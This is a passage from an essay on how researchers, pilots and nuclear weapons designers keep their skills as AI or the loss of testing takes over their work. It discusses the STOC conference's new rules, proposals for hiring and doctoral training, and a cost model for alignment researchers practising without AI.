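The simplest way to keep a skill is to keep using it. Since 2019, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required airline pilots to practise several kinds of manual flying in a simulator, including flying with unreliable airspeed readings, the fault that nearly all the Boeing 747 pilots in the 2014 study handled badly. The FAA also encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable, but does not require it.

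Researchers have no comparable rule. Manuel Rivera, a mathematician at Purdue University, has made a small start by requiring his doctoral students to tell him whether and how they use AI. His *Statement on AI usage for PhD students* (2026) argues that students learn to evaluate AI's output by wrestling with problems alone, following dead ends and finding their way out. But his rule doesn't require them to work without AI.

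A laboratory that wanted compulsory practice would first have to decide what people should practise. The 747 pilots could still handle the controls but had trouble working out what was wrong. Similarly, writing code by hand for an afternoon a week might preserve the less important skill. Researchers could instead practise choosing the next experiment before seeing the AI's suggestion, or diagnosing a failed run by themselves. Supervisors could also hide faults in ordinary work, since people search harder when they know they are being tested.

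Nobody knows how much practice would be enough. The Japanese doctors who kept up their detection rates for three years worked in a hospital where half the examination rooms had no AI, and few companies would accept that much unaided work.

### Should students get problems that AI could solve?

One young mathematician surveyed by Brandenberger and colleagues wants departments to give doctoral students small projects even if ChatGPT could do them. In Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), a group of symplectic geometers instead advises supervisors to consider whether AI could quickly solve a thesis problem, just as they would check whether somebody had already published the answer. The group expects thesis topics to become more open-ended and examiners to demand more independence and creativity.

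These proposals could suit different stages of a doctorate, with small problems in the first year and an open-ended one later. The geometers also insist that students must learn the field's techniques, because without them they can't judge AI's answers.

Reserving unsolved problems for students would be hard to enforce. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, calls a list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field". Anyone can give a model a link to a published problem and may have an answer in an hour or two. A department could keep its problems secret, but then students elsewhere couldn't work on them, and mathematicians would share even less than they do now.

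András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, objects to preserving unsolved problems to protect a familiar way of working. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues for preserving people's ability to understand and explore mathematics instead. If a model can prove a useful theorem today, leaving it unproved for a student's benefit deprives everyone else of the result.

Students can avoid this conflict by reproducing known results. They could try to prove a theorem that AI has already proved, then compare their attempt with its proof. They can't be scooped, and they quickly find out whether their approach was sensible. In laboratory science, repeating a published experiment also tests whether the original result was right. However, reproducing results teaches technique and some judgement about methods, but little about choosing questions, because students already know that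 somebody thought the question worth asking and found an answer. Students also can't usually publish this work, so departments would have to give credit for it in some other way.

Oral examinations could provide that credit. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that examiners ask a student who has given a definition what fails if one of its conditions is removed, and that they give students a failed argument to diagnose and repair. Students may have prepared with AI, but they have to answer alone. Repairing a failed argument is close to the judgement test.

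If three examiners spent two hours with each of 20 students, the examinations would take 120 hours of staff time, plus preparation. That seems manageable once or twice in a doctorate.

These are all suggestions. *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026), from CMSA, a mathematics centre at Harvard, likewise offers 24 mathematicians' recommendations as a starting point for each department's discussions.

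### What the STOC rules test

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further and changed its rules. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that people can now use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares. Such authors might flood the conference with papers they can't answer basic questions about.

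For the 2027 conference, nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. All authors must be human and must disclose any substantial use of AI. At least one author must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. The organisers describe these rules as experiments.

The limit of five submissions per author has not kept the total down. STOC listed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous editions. The organisers had thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. The list predates the video deadline, so some authors may since have dropped out. The limit also doesn't restrict how many authors can submit. ICLR, a machine-learning conference that also introduced a quota, received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the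 year before.

The video requirement has more to do with research capacity, because it is meant to show that a person understands the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare their slides with AI, but an author must give the talk and be visible in it. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

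At 25 minutes each, the 1,665 videos would last about 690 hours, which is only about seven hours for each of the 99 programme committee members if one person watches each video. But a recorded talk is a weaker test than an oral examination because nobody can interrupt with a question. It also shows only that one author understands the work, even if the paper has six authors.

In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow welcomes the video partly because it makes papers harder to mass-produce. But he worries that reviewers will mark down non-native English speakers, and he thinks the limit of five could hurt students whose supervisor co-authors many papers.

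The disclosure rule seems less useful. In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, Gasarch (2026) asks what anyone is supposed to do with the information. As he understands the rules, authors who say that AI supplied both the questions and the answers will not be penalized, so they have no reason to lie but also no reason to do more of the work themselves. Still, if thousands of authors honestly disclosed who chose their questions, researchers could see research direction passing to AI as it happened.

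### Hiring people for what they understand

Conference rules matter to young researchers mainly because publications lead to jobs. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, describes a statement on hiring by a group of theory faculty. It asks hiring committees to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. It also asks them to test more thoroughly than before whether candidates understand those works, for example in a talk at a blackboard.

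If committees followed this advice, candidates would no longer gain from a fourth recent paper and would do better to spend the time understanding their first three. The statement is not binding, however, and the exemption for earlier work favours people who already had many papers in July 2026 over those who started a doctorate that autumn, who can submit only three.

Fortnow points out that the other evidence about candidates is getting worse. Many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated, and once committees judge candidates by their AI disclosures, candidates will word them carefully. An interview is harder to fake, though it takes far more time than counting papers.

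Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, of MIT's mathematics department, propose a wider change in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026). They call the present system an "ownership culture", in which mathematicians build careers on proving results first and publishing them. They want the system to value understanding, judgement, vision and communication instead. Departments would hire and train people based largely on sustained contact with them through talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work, and would stop treating papers alone as decisive.

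Etingof and Gerovitch also propose research laboratories in which people think together, use AI carefully and check what it produces. Mathematicians would interpret AI's results, correct mistakes in the existing literature and put that literature into machine-checkable form. They respect mathematicians who prefer not to use AI, but they think the profession as a whole has "no button to opt out".

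Some of this work may not last as a human job. AI can already write long machine-checked proofs, for example. Etingof and Gerovitch argue that people will still be needed to formulate questions and set priorities, but acknowledge that AI may eventually do this better too. Their fallback argument is that mathematics exists partly to expand human understanding. That is a reason for society to pay mathematicians, but society may still choose not to.

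Judging people through long acquaintance can also be less impartial than judging them by the theorems they prove, because a committee's impression of someone's vision can depend on confidence, fluency or a famous supervisor. Departments could reduce this problem by giving every candidate the same flawed proof to repair.

*The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) also argues that mathematicians should have to show that they have contributed to human understanding to get a job. It notes that future hiring seasons will reveal what committees really valued. This would be easy to study in two years by comparing how many recent papers the new hires and the other applicants had.

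### How weapons designers have worked without nuclear tests

American nuclear weapons designers are the fullest example of a community that has tried to keep its expertise after losing the main way to check it. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, then stopped in September 1992. The following year Congress set up what became the Stockpile Stewardship Program, to keep the weapons reliable and the designers competent without further explosions.

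Each year, technicians take some warheads apart to look for signs of ageing. Scientists use X-rays to film mock weapons imploding, and carry out experiments with plutonium that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. They check computer simulations against these results and against records of the old tests. The directors of the three weapons laboratories then report whether they still have confidence in the weapons and whether testing needs to resume.

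Two of the programme's laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, design nuclear explosives separately and review each other's work, and each laboratory uses a "red team" to challenge its annual assessment. In 2015 Congress added a programme to exercise all the skills needed to design and produce a weapon and to pass them to younger staff. Designers can therefore practise on weapons that the country may never build, much as a student might practise on theorems that AI has already proved.

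In the mid-2020s the government spent about $3 billion a year on the research and engineering behind stewardship, within a weapons budget of about $19 billion. The National Ignition Facility, a laser at Livermore that compresses capsules of fuel until they undergo fusion, cost around $3.5 billion to build. Not all of this money preserves expertise, since the facilities also help maintain the weapons and support other science.

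Critics disagree about what the money has bought. Some doubt that people who have never seen one of their designs explode can know when to distrust a simulation. They have reason for concern, because simulations had predicted that the laser would reach ignition, the point at which fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers, but a campaign to reach it failed in 2012. Scientists succeeded only in December 2022. Others think the country could maintain its existing weapons for much less, and that the programme mostly sustains large laboratories and makes new designs easier.

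JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reported in 2009 that the existing warheads could last decades longer with the methods already in use. But it worried about the expertise behind them, because the programme's funding was unstable and staff felt their mission had lost importance. Money and equipment may not keep a reserve going if talented people come to think the work doesn't matter.

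The failed predictions about the laser also show that the designers could detect errors in their simulations, because they had built an experiment that could contradict them. A reserve of alignment researchers would similarly need hard problems with answers that don't come from the AI under suspicion. But the weapons designers have never had to show that they could produce a new weapon that works when tested. The programme is therefore good evidence of how to keep a community busy and confident, but weaker evidence that the community has kept its full ability.

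### What would a reserve cost one research group?

Few research groups could build a giant laser, but they could set aside some of their staff's time. Suppose an alignment group has 20 researchers and a budget of $10 million a year. Everyone works without AI for half a day a week, or 10% of the time. If AI multiplies a person's output by *m* and people spend a share *u* of their time without it, the group gives up this fraction of its potential output:

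*u* × (1 − 1/*m*)

If AI makes people five times as productive, the group loses 8% of its output, so a 12-month project takes 13 months. Hiring enough people to make up the difference would cost about $870,000 a year, assuming output rises in line with the budget. The table shows the loss for other cases.

| AI multiplies output by | 5% of time unaided | 10% unaided | 50% unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
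| 2 | 2.5% | 5% | 25% |
| 5 | 4% | 8% | 40% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 9% | 45% |

However good AI becomes, the share of output lost to practising without it never exceeds the share of time spent practising. The loss would be smaller if people's agents kept working while they practised, or if practice made people better at directing the agents. It therefore depends mostly on how much practice people need. Half a day a week is worth giving up for a group whose mistakes could be disastrous, but if researchers need as much unaided work as the Japanese doctors did, the group would lose 40% of its output.

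The group could instead have two of its 20 members work permanently without AI, with the same 8% loss. Those two would stay in much better practice, but the other 18 would get no practice. The two might also lose touch with the AI research they were supposed to judge. Rotating people through the role for a year at a time would spread the practice, but each person's turn would come only once a decade.

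The group also needs to know whether the practice is working. Suppose it gives people studies with a hidden error, and they find 60% of the errors. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 50%, using a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the group would need about 300 reviews before the fall and 300 after, or 15 per person each time. Noticing a fall to 40% would take only about 75 reviews before and 75 after.

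A practical schedule might be four studies per person every three months, or 80 reviews per round. At half a day per study, each person would spend eight of their roughly 22 unaided days a year on this. The group would probably notice a sudden fall to 40% at the next test. But if the rate slipped by five percentage points a year, the group would have to pool each year's results and would probably not be sure of the decline until the end of the third year, when the rate would have fallen by 15 points.

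Researchers would also need to draw each person's studies at random from a large collection. If all 20 people reviewed the same four, one unusually difficult study could be mistaken for a loss of skill. Someone has to write these studies and keep them from the AI, and the figures above don't include that work.

### Why restraint fails when rivals use AI

Individuals and small groups can adopt any of these measures, but doing so may put them at a disadvantage. One respondent to the survey of young mathematicians could compete with colleagues who use as much AI as possible, but dislikes working that way and expects to be slightly less employable for choosing not to. The research group whose visitor sent an AI-generated proof had chosen to use little AI but couldn't protect that choice.

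*Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) describes the choice to use AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Suppose two equally good candidates want the same job and the committee mostly counts papers. If neither uses AI, each has a 50% chance. If only one uses it, that person's chance rises to 90%. Using AI adds 40 percentage points to a candidate's chance whatever the other does. But if both use it, each is back to a 50% chance and has lost the practice of doing the work without AI.

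Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, used AI to solve a significant problem about queues. He and his supervisor then spent three weeks improving the proof until they felt they had found the right idea behind it. Partway through, he became anxious that somebody else would publish first. Most of the gain in human understanding came from those three weeks, but under the present system, spending them mainly put his claim to the result at risk.

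He wants hiring committees and journals to announce now which kinds of work they will reward, without waiting for the whole field to agree. A single department can do this, and candidates who want to work there will notice. But most candidates apply to dozens of departments, so they will keep producing papers quickly until many departments have done the same.

A rule that changes rewards would probably work better than a ban, because people could ignore a ban, as some of Shen and Tamkin's recruits did. Chess and Go officials can forbid engines because they watch the players. Nobody can supervise research that way, since it takes months and happens anywhere, but examiners can question a candidate in a room for two hours. If that examination decided who got the job, candidates would have a selfish reason to practise, and committees wouldn't need to know who had used AI at home.

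AI companies have so far funded efforts to get mathematicians to use AI. According to the *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to supply $2 million in AI credits for a Caltech event starting on 30 October, where participants would try to solve open problems by prompting models. The letter's signatories feared that other mathematicians would have to spend months verifying the results. The Simons Foundation's programme with the two companies won't fund efforts to maintain mathematicians' ability to work without AI either.

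No AI developer or research funder is known to maintain a group of researchers who work without AI, or to test regularly what its researchers can do unaided. Anthropic's experiment on learning to code measured unaided skill, but it tested outside engineers once, on a single programming library. OpenAI publishes figures on how many research tasks its agents complete and how much its researchers use those agents. At little expense, it could also publish how well its researchers do on a few dozen tasks without AI.

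AI companies face the same dilemma as the two job candidates. A company that gives up 8% of its output to keep its researchers in practice may fall behind one that gives up nothing. A regulator could remove much of this disadvantage by treating AI developers as the FAA treats airlines, requiring practice and regular tests for the people who check safety research. The regulator couldn't bind rivals in other countries, but by the illustrative group's figures, a company that complied would fall behind those rivals by about one month a year.
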